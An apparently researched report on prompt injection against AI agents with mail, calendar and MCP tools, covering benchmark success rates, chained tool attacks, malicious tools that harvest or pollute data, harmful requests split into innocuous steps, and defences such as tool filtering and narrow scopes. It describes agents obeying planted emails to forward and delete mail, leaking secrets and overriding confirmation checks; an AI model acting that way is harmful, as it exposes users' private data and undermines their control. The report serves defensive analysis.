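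Four general methods of marking or warning about untrusted text made little difference, leaving the attack success rate between 71% and 73%. The researchers' own defence stopped all 480 attacks. It checks an email's claims about the mailbox against the mail service's records, and then whether the proposed action fits the user's task. But they designed it specifically for this kind of attack, so it may be much less effective against an email that makes no claim about the mailbox.

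### How often attacks succeed now

The newest models resist much better than most, at least in one independent comparison. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* takes realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and adds attacks based on ones the company has found in real products. The attacker might want to steal data, install ransomware or change a system without permission. These are some of the results:

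| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

Across the 21 models in the original comparison, 34.9% of attacks succeeded. The gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 is probably real, but the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could easily be due to chance. The comparison doesn't include the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

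Newer models aren't always safer. Attacks succeeded 91.4% of the time against Grok 4.5 and 33.3% against Grok 4.7, but they succeeded more often against Kimi K3.1 Pro than against Kimi K3, where the rate was 31.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5 had the same rate.

PromptArmor sells security services, and it built the test to include attacks that work on the best models. Its figures are therefore likely higher than those for a typical attack, although a real attacker would also choose attacks that work.

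Other tests rank the models differently. According to *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article from the German consultancy ctsd, GPT-6 Astra failed in 8.5% of tests with text planted in documents, emails or web pages, and Claude Opus 5 failed in 4.8%, the reverse of PromptArmor's order. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a benchmark from Gray Swan, another company that tests AI security. A buyer who chose a model by any one of these rankings would rely heavily on that test's choice of attacks.

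The developers' figures also depend on whether the attack comes from the user (a direct injection) or from text the agent reads (an indirect one). According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded, compared with one direct attack in 10,000. The indirect figure is the relevant one for a mailbox, because the attacker's text arrives in the messages the agent reads.

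### One attempt and many

An attacker whose email has a one in 35 chance of working can keep sending more. If every attempt had the same 2.87% chance and the attempts were independent, the formula for long runs would apply here too. The attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 emails, and a 95% chance after about 100. An attacker who doesn't need to target a particular user can also send one email each to 10,000 people. At the same rate, about 287 of their agents would follow the email's instructions.

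Real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases.

If the attempts had been independent, the attacker would have reached 79% by the eighth try and virtually 100% long before the 200th. The most likely explanation is that the attack succeeds quickly in some cases and keeps failing in others, however often it is repeated. Repetition therefore helps an attacker less than the formula suggests, but it still raised the success rate from under one in five to nearly four in five.

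Extra safeguards lowered the figure at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. A developer could reasonably want these safeguards, but they aren't enough on their own to protect a mailbox that anyone can write to.

The relevant rate depends on the attacker. The single-attempt rate is a fair guide to the risk from one planted email that a user's agent happens to read. The rate over many attempts is a better guide to the risk from a determined attacker with a particular target, though even that may be too low if the attacker can learn from failures. Wu and colleagues note that an attacker can refine an email offline, against the same model the victim uses, and then send only the finished version, so the victim's mail service would receive only one attempt.

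PromptArmor labels its results "k=5", which probably means five runs of each test. That makes them hard to compare with a rate for one attempt or for 200.

### The same attack with different tools

Most of these tests compare models or attacks and keep the toolset the same. *InjecAgent* always gives the agent the tool that the attacker wants it to call. In the controlled trials by Wu and colleagues, a missing tool or permission explained only 7 of the 127 failed attacks. The success rates in both studies therefore describe agents that were able to do the harm, and they don't measure how much safer an agent would be with fewer tools.

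One defence in the email study was Progent, a program that limits an agent's tool calls according to its current task. When Wu and colleagues repeated their attacks with Progent in place, the success rate fell from 73.5% to 26.7%. The emails and the models were the same, so the difference should come mainly from calls that Progent refused. AgentDojo also found that giving the agent only the tools its task needs sharply reduced successful attacks.

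The remaining 26.7% amounts to 128 attacks. Without any defence, 95 of the successful attacks only misled the user, which requires no harmful tool call. If Progent stopped none of those, they would make up about three quarters of the 128. Limits on tools would then have worked better against theft, phishing and deletion than the overall figure suggests, but hardly at all against false answers.

The type of access also seems to matter. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, compared with the attack's 78.6% success rate in the graphical interface. The article calls this the same attack in both places, but the settings differ in what the model reads, what the attacker can write and what the agent can do, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the tools.

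The developer's instructions can also have a large effect, even with the same emails. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested 11 models with ten sets of instructions on ordinary phishing emails, which contained nothing aimed at an AI. The models only had to decide whether to follow or block a link. GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, let through fewer than 1% of the emails when its instructions put security first and 97% when they emphasised efficiency.

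Some of that protection is fragile. The best instructions told models to check whether a link's address matched the sender's. When the attacker registered one domain for both, the models still followed the instruction correctly, but the share of phishing emails they caught fell by as much as half.

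## Harm from sequences of calls and from several applications together

Some harm appears only when an agent makes several calls in a particular order. Suppose a manager asks the agent to schedule a meeting with a job candidate about an offer. The agent calls `get_thread` to read about the offer, and the thread includes a discussion of how much more the company would pay. It then calls `create_event`, invites the candidate and pastes the discussion into the notes as background, where the candidate can read it. Each call is routine by itself, but if the agent had created the event before reading the thread, it couldn't have included the discussion in the notes.

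Planted text could lead to the same two calls, though no attacker was involved here. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists such chains as a separate threat, with a database query followed by an email as one example. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) treats them as a mistake by developers, who let one tool's output pass into another without trimming it or checking where it will go.

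A sequence of calls can also destroy data. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to compress an important document into an archive, then to delete the original because the archive contains everything, and finally to free up space by deleting all archives. The archived copy still exists after the second request, but the third deletes it without mentioning the document.

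### Counting the sequences

The ten example tools allow 10 × 10 = 100 different sequences of two calls, including those that call the same tool twice.

| | Mail alone | Calendar alone | Both together | Possible only with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 6 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Ordered pairs | 36 | 16 | 100 | 48 |
| Ordered triples | 216 | 64 | 1,000 | 720 |
| Pairs from an entry point to an exit point | 2 | 2 | 9 | 5 |

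The 48 mixed pairs include `get_thread` followed by `create_event`. Five of them lead from an entry point to an exit point: four can carry text from the mailbox into an event, and one can carry it from the calendar into an email. (This assumes that guests can see an event's notes.)

The general formulas are:

```
sequences of k calls with n tools:           n^k
mixed pairs from two applications
  with m and n tools:                        (m + n)^2 − m^2 − n^2 = 2mn
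pairs from e entry points to x exit points:  e × x
```

Doubling the number of tools therefore quadruples the number of pairs. The Codex session from August had 21 tools for Gmail and 15 for Google Calendar, which make 666 pairs if both calls must use the same application and 1,296 if the agent can mix them. All 232 tools in that session make 53,824 pairs.

A second application can also provide an exit point that the first one lacks. Google's public Gmail server has no exit point, but a user who connects Google's Calendar server as well may add one.

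### Most sequences are harmless

These counts are upper limits on how many combinations of tools could be dangerous, and hardly any of the sequences matter. For example, one of the 100 pairs is labeling one message and then labeling another, which is harmless.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that users install to extend an agent. A program scanned 1,520 skills from a public registry for eight abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network, and checked for ten risky combinations of these abilities. It found a risky combination within more than half of the individual skills and none within the other 651.

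Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, ignoring order. The program flagged 22.25% of the pairs because the two skills together had a risky combination that neither had alone. Two language models first classified a sample of 200 flagged combinations, and a person made the final decisions. Only an estimated 18.2% of flagged combinations were real risks, with an uncertainty range of 11.3% to 27.4%. By a rougher calculation, about 4% of all pairs were risky.

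So the objection is right about most pairs, but someone who installed 20 of these skills at random would have 190 pairs, and at a rate of 4%, about eight of them would be risky.

A risky pair of skills also doesn't always lead to harm. Wang and colleagues asked models with selected pairs installed to download a program and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 began the download in all 39 trials and ran the program in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a separate comparison, models complied most often when no skills were installed, in 17 of 18 trials. The request and the model evidently mattered more than the pair.

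The counts also leave out the arguments passed to each call. `get_thread` followed by `send_message` is the same pair whether the agent forwards a lunch menu to a colleague or payroll data to a stranger, so a pair that is usually useful can still do serious harm.

### The lethal trifecta

Instead of counting every sequence, a developer can look for the few abilities that make theft possible. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three:

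- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry stolen data

An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data from an agent with all three. Willison argues that MCP makes this risk easy to overlook because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources. Each tool's maker can fix its own product but can't control which other tools the user has connected.

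A mailbox supplies both untrusted content and private data. In Willison's example, an attacker emails the assistant and asks it to forward the user's password reset emails and then delete them. With the example toolset, this takes `search_threads`, `send_message` and `delete_message`. The attacker could use the forwarded emails to take over accounts the agent isn't connected to, and the user wouldn't find the emails in the inbox afterwards.

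Multiplying the number of tools that have each of the three abilities gives the number of triples that fit the pattern. In the example, three tools both bring in outsiders' text and read private data, and three tools can send text out, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of the 1,000 triples fit. Four of these use only mail tools, and two use only calendar tools. If no tool has one of the abilities, no triple fits, which is why Willison advises users to avoid combining all three. Removing only some of the tools with an ability helps much less. Without `send_message`, 18 of the 27 triples would remain.

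### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

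An agent that needs all three should not act on its own. At a minimum, a person or another reliable check has to approve its actions.

Meta uses an email assistant as an example. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, which removes A, or work in a test environment with no private data, which removes B. It could also send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person checks the draft, which restricts C. An agent's properties may change during a session. For example, it could search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

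Property C covers more than Willison's third ability, because changing state includes deletion. This matters for attacks that don't need an exit point:

| Agent | Full trifecta? | Rule of Two properties | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and sends mail | Yes | A, B, C | A planted email makes it forward the payroll |
| Reads and deletes mail | No | A, B, C | A planted email makes it delete a bank's fraud warning |
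| Only reads mail | No | A, B | A planted email makes it give the user a false payment address |
| Manages files from trusted sources only | No | B, C | It deletes the last copy of a document by mistake |

The agent that reads and deletes mail passes Willison's trifecta test because it can't send data out of the mailbox. The trifecta is meant only for data theft, so a developer who used it as a general safety test would miss the risk of deletion, which Meta's rule covers.

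Neither test catches the last case, in which the user makes the three requests about archives. The document is lost even though every file and instruction came from someone the agent was right to trust. Meta says the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, or against less serious results of injection, such as a misleading answer.

### Whether these tests replace counting

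Both tests are better than a raw count for deciding whether an agent needs supervision. They pick out the sequences that matter, such as the nine pairs that lead from an entry point to an exit point. They also work for a shell, which would count as one tool but has all three of Willison's abilities.

But a yes-or-no test can give the same answer in quite different situations. The example mailbox has the full trifecta, and so does the calendar, since its invitations come from outsiders, its events are private and its guests may see the notes. Connecting the two doesn't change the answer, but an invitation that could previously expose only the user's schedule can now expose the user's mail, and the number of pairs of entry and exit points rises from two in each application to nine across both. The count is useful to a developer who has accepted all three properties but still needs to know which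 routes to watch.

The tests therefore refine the count. They are most informative when each application has only some of the abilities and the user adds the missing ones by connecting another application.

### Chains across real MCP servers

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined how often public MCP servers supply the tools for such an attack. They searched 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools for ones that bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. A language model and three human reviewers picked 5,666 candidates from the tool descriptions. The team then ran the candidates in a real client, and 1,062 of them (8.7% of all the tools) did what the attack would need.

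Of those, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. A user who had installed all of them would have 487 × 406 × 190, or about 37.6 million, possible chains of three. Nobody has that many tools, so this upper limit has little practical use.

At least one of these tools appeared on 370 servers (27.2%), but only two servers had all three abilities. Most complete chains would therefore need several servers, and someone who reviewed each server separately would rarely see a complete chain.

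The count of two is probably too low. Zhao and colleagues list only 11 tools that both bring in outside text and read private data, but any tool that reads a mailbox does both. They used the same Gmail server to bring in text in one test and to send data out in another. The figure of 8.7% may also be too low, because about 30% of servers required accounts or access tokens that were hard to obtain.

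The researchers then built ten chains from popular tools, nine of them across different servers, and tried each one ten times. They planted instructions in a web page or an email, and a simulated user made a routine request that led the agent to read that page or email. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor, and didn't ask for approval.

The researchers emphasise that nine of the ten chains worked at least once. Of the 100 attempts, 36 succeeded. The most reliable chain, which worked eight times, fetched a web page, read a local file and sent it by Gmail. A chain within a single Microsoft 365 server worked three times. The one that never worked combined a web page, a project board and a tool for naming folders in a music collection. The researchers think the agent was less willing to combine tools with so little in common. If that's right, an agent's mail and calendar tools are more dangerous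 together than expected from their number alone, because people often use them together.

How often the attack worked depended heavily on the model. Zhao and colleagues tried the web page, file and Gmail chain with several models in five client programs, using three styles of planted text. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts. The attack succeeded in 53 of 75 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 45 of 60 against DeepSeek R1. Against GPT-4.1, it succeeded in 9 of 15 attempts in one client, Codex, but in only 3 of 60 in the other four, so the client program can matter too.

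The planted text in these tests was fairly simple, so the perfect scores don't show that the problem was solved with those models. Wu and colleagues later disguised an attack as a repair and succeeded more than half the time against the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Developers also can't count on users to stop a chain of calls. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 20% of new users, and over 40% of more experienced ones, let their agent run every call without approval.

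### The Git and Filesystem servers

Every tool in the chains above worked as its makers intended. Combining two servers can also make an ordinary bug much worse. In January, The Hacker News (2026) reported on three vulnerabilities in the official MCP server that Anthropic maintains for Git, a program that records the history of files in a folder.

Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* explains how planted text could lead an agent to read or delete files that the user had never meant to share with it, because the server didn't check which folder a call referred to. This attack required only the Git server.

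To run a program of their choice on the user's computer, the researchers needed both the Git server and the official Filesystem server, which could write files. The Git server could start tracking a new folder, the Filesystem server could change Git's settings for that folder, and Git would then run a command from those settings.

The user didn't always need to install the Filesystem server, because many code editors have a built-in tool for writing files that also worked. A list of connected servers could therefore have shown only half of the combination.

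Cyata first reported the problem in June 2025, but the report was closed as informative. Anthropic reopened the case after a second report in July, which included running programs, and fixed the flaws in December. According to Briefly's *Anthropic quietly fixed flaws in its Git MCP server*, Yarden Porat of Cyata told The Register that the two servers made "a toxic combination" and that there was no sign of real attacks.

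This case was easier to repair than most harmful sequences. The Git server had accepted folders it should have refused, and an update to the server fixed that. But when an agent reads a private thread and then invites an outside guest, neither tool has a bug to fix.

### A dishonest tool among honest ones

All the tools discussed so far come from honest developers. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the NDSS security conference, studies what one malicious tool can do to the others. The malicious tool can't read the other tools' results directly, but the agent passes information from one tool to the next, and an attacker can write the tool so that the agent passes information to it.

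The slides for *Les Dissonances* give an example. A user mentions having $3,000 and asks whether to buy Apple stock. The agent has legitimate tools for news, prices and analysis, but the news tool needs the company's stock symbol. A malicious tool offers symbol lookup. The model can supply Apple's symbol without a tool, but it calls the malicious tool anyway.

The tool can then require the user's net worth as an argument, which the agent fills in from the conversation. The researchers call this harvesting. The tool can also return the symbol of a different company, Applied Digital, which they call polluting. The legitimate price tool then correctly reports Applied Digital's price of $36 instead of Apple's $230, and the legitimate analysis tool recommends buying.

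To find out how many tools were exposed to this, the researchers built a scanner called Chord and tested 66 real tools from two popular collections, LangChain and Llama-Index. For each one, Chord generated a malicious tool and checked whether an agent would call it just before or just after the real one. The 2025 version of *Les Dissonances* describes five test runs for each position. If the malicious tool succeeded in fewer than three, Chord could rewrite its description and try again.

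Chord got agents to call a malicious tool alongside 50 of the 66 tools tested, or about 75%. The malicious tools could harvest data from 72% of those 50 and pollute the results of 68%, so each attack worked on slightly more than half of the 66. These rates apply to a capable attacker who designs a tool for one particular target and has already got it into the agent's toolset, which is much harder than sending an email. This is still plausible, because LangChain's documentation recommends importing whole sets of tools rather than choosing them one by one, and a malicious tool could be hidden in a set.

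Suppose the user of the ten example tools adds a small date-reformatting tool from an unknown developer. If the developer is dishonest, the tool is both an entry point and an exit point, though it looks like neither, because the developer can choose what it returns and may receive whatever the agent passes to it. The number of pairs from an entry point to an exit point then rises from 3 × 3 = 9 to 4 × 4 = 16.

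Attackers can also divide an attack between servers. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) includes an attack whose parts are each harmless alone: one server puts private data into its output, and another receives that data in an ordinary request and sends it on.

### Requests that look harmless one at a time

The example with the archives comes from *STAC*, a test in which the attacker is the user or someone who has taken over the user's account. The test contains 483 cases. In each one, a program works out a series of two to six calls in which only the last does harm, checks that the calls work in a simulated environment, and writes innocent-looking requests for them.

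The attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average against eight models, including GPT-4.1, with up to three attempts at the final step. Fewer than 2% of the requests looked harmful when judged separately. This is good evidence that a model that evaluates only the latest request can fail to detect that a conversation is leading to harm.

The test is weaker evidence about how much the sequence itself contributes. The models received an invented conversation in which the early steps had already happened, and the test measured only whether they would take the last one. In the 390 cases where the researchers also tried a single request without that history, it succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full sequence, so these models would often have done the harm without the earlier steps.

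Preparing the sequence of calls in advance made a bigger difference with real tools. On 32 tasks that used actual MCP servers for files and web browsing, prepared sequences succeeded against GPT-4.1 35.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for attacks improvised from the goal alone. The sample is small, and GPT-4.1 also planned the attacks and judged the results. None of the eight models is recent, so the percentages probably overstate the risk with current ones.

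### Sequences that leak without an attacker

The job candidate in the first example received the company's salary discussion because the agent copied too much from one application into another. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents make this kind of mistake. It gave five models 147 tasks with eight trustworthy MCP servers, including ones for files, databases, Git, a shell and a browser. Nobody tried to manipulate the agents.

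The researchers placed invented passwords and access keys in the agents' files and databases. A program then checked everything the agents wrote for these strings. Some tasks required the agent to copy everything, including the strings. The main result covers only tasks that required something new, such as a summary, a report or a script, where the agent could have left the strings out.

In those tasks, the agents moved sensitive data where it didn't belong in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs, depending on the model. The rate varied even more with the route the data took. For GPT-5.4, it ranged from zero on some routes to 74.4% on the worst, and the leaks were concentrated in tasks where the agent took data from a browser, for example to export an administrator's page to a file. These results support assessing an agent by particular pairs of source and destination, as the count of entry and exit points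 does, rather than by its model or number of tools.

Most of these leaks were less serious than theft. The password usually ended up in another file or database on the same system, where no outsider would see it unless someone shared it. But people do share reports, and an agent asked to email a client a report containing the password would expose it.

In the best case, instructions in the prompt reduced the rate to 0.3% with one model, and the agent still completed 80.5% of its tasks. A general reminder to be careful had little effect, and the same prompts worked less well with other models.

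## Removing tools and narrowing permissions

A developer can decide what an agent will be able to call before it reads anything, so that the decision doesn't depend on how the model reacts to an email. Suppose the developer of the ten-tool agent wants it to prepare mail but never send any. The mail server could leave out `send_message`, the host application could hide the tool from the model, or the user could grant a token that doesn't permit sending. Each restriction leaves a different gap:

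| Restriction | How mail could still go out |
|---|---|
| The server has no `send_message` | Other software sends it with the same token |
| The host hides `send_message` from the model | The model calls the tool anyway and the host passes the call on |
| The token doesn't permit sending | The agent uses a browser where the user is signed in to the mailbox |

Hiding a tool from the model is the weakest of these measures, because the model can still write a call to it. An attacker who knows the server can put the tool's exact name in an email that the model reads. The host can block the call by checking it against the list of tools it gave the model. Without that check, the host forwards the call and the server runs it.

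A missing permission is the hardest restriction to get around, because the mail service refuses the call no matter which program makes it. If the token allows more than the listed tools need, the unused permissions remain available to any other program that holds the token, to an attacker who finds a bug in the server, and to any tool the server adds later.

### Leaving a tool out of the server

Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes three settings on a server for Proton's mail service. With `readonly`, the agent gets no tool that can change mail or files. With `organise`, it can file, label and draft mail, but doesn't get the five tools that send it. With `full`, it gets every tool.

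The company argues for removing tools because an agent can't be talked into using a tool it was never given. If the agent has the tool and refuses to use it, the refusal becomes part of the conversation, where planted text may persuade the agent to reverse it.

This argument is convincing when the model can override the refusal. In the `full` setting, the sending tools run only if the model passes `confirmed=true`, which it should do after showing the user the message. Considus admits that a manipulated model could set that value on its own. The argument is weaker when ordinary code blocks the call every time, because no wording can change the result. Even then, the refusal reveals that the tool exists, and the model may try another way to do the same thing.

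Removing tools also has a benefit that has nothing to do with attackers, because models choose better from shorter lists of the right tools.

It is hard to find every tool that has the unwanted effect. In the example, an agent without `send_message` can still put text in an invitation, and `label_message` may still be able to move mail to Trash. The developer has to check whether each remaining tool can produce the effect with any of the arguments it accepts.

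### Read-only modes and tool tiers

When started with `--read-only`, the community server workspace-mcp requests only Google's read-only scopes and drops every tool that needs write permission, according to PyPI's *Google Workspace MCP Server*. If the server failed to drop one of those tools, Google would still refuse the call.

An agent in this mode can't delete or send anything through the server, but a planted email can still make it mislead the user or pass private mail to a tool from another server.

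The server's tool tiers sort tools by how often people need them and how much of Google's usage quota they consume, not by risk. The smallest tier, "core", has four Gmail tools: one searches, two read messages and one sends them. These four provide everything in Willison's lethal trifecta. The tool for writing drafts is in the next tier, along with those for labels and filters. Someone who picked "core" for safety would get an agent that can read the whole mailbox and email anyone, but can't save a draft for the user to check.

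The server's permission levels are better suited to security. Gmail has five, each including the ones before it: `readonly`, `organize`, `drafts`, `send` and `full`. Other services have only `readonly` and `full`, so a user can't let the agent create calendar events without also letting it delete them. Removing tools wouldn't separate these two actions either, because a single tool, `manage_event`, does both.

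Users can combine a level with a tier, sometimes with odd results. An example on PyPI sets Gmail to `organize` and the tier to "core". The labelling tools are in a higher tier, so the agent should get only the three tools that search and read, although its token presumably still allows it to reorganise the mailbox.

The `drafts` level has a similar mismatch. Gmail's main scopes for writing drafts also permit sending, so the server can leave out the sending tool but probably still needs a token that allows sending.

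This matters because the package also works from the command line, with the same credentials. An agent with a terminal on the same computer might run `workspace-mcp --cli send_gmail_message` even though `send_gmail_message` isn't in its toolset. Unless the command-line mode applies the same restrictions, only the token's scope could block the call.

### Switches in the host application

Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot Studio have settings for turning off individual tools of a connected application, though the options depend on the product and the plan. A host with these settings fetches the server's full list of tools, removes those the user or administrator has turned off, and gives the model the rest. This does not change the server or the token, so turning off a tool in one assistant has no effect in a second assistant connected to the same mailbox.

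A host can enable every tool the user hasn't blocked, or only the tools the user has approved. Google's Gmail server has gained several tools since June. Under the first design, a user who had turned off the riskiest tools in June would have found the new ones turned on. Requiring approval would have kept them off, which is safer for a server that changes this often but makes more work for the user.

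Other switches cover whole servers or services. In Gemini Enterprise, Google has administrators list the MCP servers their developers may connect to. Such a list keeps out a malicious server from an unknown developer, but an administrator who approves a mail server also approves every tool it offers, including any added later. Google's command-line program once had a switch for each service, described in Mintlify's *MCP server*, that let a user expose Drive without Gmail. These switches disappeared when the developers removed the program's MCP server.

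### Narrower scopes

Narrowing a scope is the most direct way to apply least privilege, but a scope permits a kind of action, not a specific one. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope covers the operator, such as "send", and not the operands, such as the recipient and the text. An agent with `gmail.send` can therefore send Ana a note about Thursday or the payroll.

It can also be unclear which scope is the narrowest. Google publishes a catalogue that lists, for every method of 517 interfaces, the scopes that authorise it. Any one of the listed scopes is enough and, as *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes, Google leaves the choice to the developer. Both `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose` let a program read drafts, for example. The first also lets it read all received mail, while the second also lets it send. Neither contains the other, so a developer choosing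 between them has to decide which extra power is worse. (Google has a narrower scope for reading drafts, which settles this case, but a developer can't count on finding one.)

MiniScope, a system for choosing an agent's permissions, treats this as an optimisation problem. It works out which scopes contain which others, and then uses an integer program, a calculation in which every choice is yes or no, to find the cheapest set that covers the agent's calls. A program of this kind has the following general form:

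```
minimise    Σ cost(s) · x(s)
subject to  for every call the task needs,
            x(s) = 1 for at least one scope s that authorises it
            x(s) is 0 or 1
```

Suppose the task is to read Ana's last email and save a draft reply. The developer can request `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose` together, or `gmail.modify` alone. In the six rows of the earlier table of Gmail scopes, `gmail.readonly` permits 2 operations, `gmail.compose` permits 3 and `gmail.modify` permits 5, so both options total 5.

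The two options tie because the pair's total counts reading drafts twice, but they aren't equally good. The pair permits four distinct operations, while `gmail.modify` permits five, including moving mail to Trash. A developer who requested the fewest scopes would pick `gmail.modify`, the wider option. The weights here are invented, and better ones would break the tie, but someone has to choose them. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, MiniScope's paper doesn't discuss whether the best answer is unique.

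*Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites a study by Dimova and colleagues in which 18.5% of the websites and services that used OAuth requested scopes they didn't need. Those were ordinary web programs, which do much the same thing every day. An unnecessary scope is more dangerous in an agent, because a stranger's email can influence how the agent uses it.

### A toolset for each task

All these restrictions stay the same from one request to the next, so an agent that sometimes has to send mail can always send mail. A tool filter instead chooses the tools for each task. The model selects the tools it will need based on the user's request before the agent reads any email, so an attacker's text in an email comes too late to influence the choice. The software then removes the other tools until the task is finished.

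*AgentDojo* tested such a filter in 2024, and the filter reportedly reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. In the ten-tool example, if the user asks whether anything in the inbox is urgent, the agent needs only `search_threads` and `get_thread`. A planted instruction to forward bank statements then fails, even if the model tries to follow it, because the agent has no tool for sending.

The filter doesn't protect against an attack that needs the same tools as the user's task. For example, answering a supplier's question about an invoice requires `send_message`, which the agent can also use to write to the attacker. A filter that checks only tool names can't distinguish the two calls.

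Choosing tools in advance also works poorly when nobody can know which ones the task will need. If the user says "do whatever Ana asks in her last email", the agent has to read the email first. If the software then refuses to add tools, the task may go undone. If it lets the email determine which tools the agent gets, that defeats the purpose of restricting them. In a long conversation, text planted during one request may still be in the model's input during a later one, so it can include an instruction to wait until the agent has a tool for sending.

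Progent addresses part of this by restricting arguments as well as tools. For the supplier's question, its rules could allow `send_message` only to the supplier's address. In the study by Wu and colleagues, 26.7% of attacks still worked against Progent. That figure can't be compared directly with the tool filter's 7.5%, because the attacks were different.

*Beyond OAuth* proposes building the same idea into the permission itself. Its system, PAUTH, authorises only the operations and arguments that the user's request implies, so the service can refuse any other payment or email. In tests on *AgentDojo* and on a separate OpenClaw installation, PAUTH allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call.

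A perfect score on a fixed set of tasks is encouraging, but the requests in those tasks are fairly precise. A real request such as "sort this out with the supplier" doesn't determine the recipients or amounts. Someone has to fill in those details, and if the model does so after reading the supplier's email, the attacker may be able to influence them.

### Permissions of the code behind a tool

An MCP server is a program with its own permissions. Many servers run directly on the user's computer, often with all the permissions of the user's account. If a developer removes `write_file` from such a server's tool list, the agent can no longer request it, but the server program can still write files.

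To find out what such programs do, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, collected the source code of 2,562 servers from MCP Market, a directory. They searched the code automatically for functions that use sensitive resources:

| Resource | Servers that use it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 1,438 | 56% |
| System (such as starting other programs) | 1,237 | 48% |
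| Files | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | 25 | 1% |

One example is a blog-publishing server that can run system commands and copy files without restriction. A user who installed it would probably expect it to do little more than upload text.

The study shows that powerful functions are common, but it doesn't show how many servers have more power than they need. A weather server, for example, can't work without the network, but it would still count as one of the 1,438. Measuring excessive privilege would have required comparing each server's functions with its purpose.

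The finding that less popular servers are riskier is also doubtful. Li and colleagues attribute 1,837 sensitive calls to the servers with the fewest stars on GitHub, far more than to popular ones. But their figures look like counts of servers rather than calls. For example, the network figures for each category of server add up to about 1,500, only slightly more than the number of servers that use the network. If so, unpopular servers probably have the highest count because there are so many of them.

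Adam and colleagues at Brown University designed a way to check a tool's code against the user's policy. Before anyone runs the tool, an automatic analysis of the code lists its possible effects, such as writing files or contacting the network. When the agent requests a call, the software around the model compares that list with the policy. In their example, a tool secretly reports the size of each file. Its list would include a network effect, so a policy for confidential code would block the call.

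Such an analysis has to consider everything the code might do, so on its own it would reject useful tools too. A tool that can write to any folder fails a policy that permits only the project folder, even if the call being checked writes only there. The researchers therefore have the tool's developer wrap each risky step in a small sandbox that enforces the policy for that call. The analysis then checks that every risky step is wrapped.

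They compared four setups in three situations. Each situation had a version in which the agent did only what the user wanted and a version with an unwanted effect:

| Protection | Wanted versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

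The single sandbox did badly both at allowing requested actions and at blocking harmful ones. Its fixed rule against changing certain settings files blocked a change the user had asked for. It also let a secret key go to GitHub, because its rules were the same whether or not the project contained a secret.

Six test cases show that the design can work, but the researchers call the results preliminary. They replayed recorded sessions and assumed that a correct policy already existed, though writing one may be the hardest part. The prototype also handles only servers written in Rust, and their developers would have to change their code.

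It would help less with a mailbox, because the analysis can't examine an outside web service and the prototype restricts network access by domain. Saving a Gmail draft, sending it and deleting the original all involve requests to Google, so a domain rule would allow all three or block all three.

### Google's rule for agents

Google will soon decide much of this itself for Gmail. From 1 February 2027, software that reaches Google Workspace and "is or is driven by an AI Agent" must use one of Google's MCP servers. Smith quotes the rule from an addendum to Google's developer terms. TrustList's *Google Workspace will make AI agents use its MCP servers* reports that the command-line program is also acceptable, and Google presents both as ways to connect an agent.

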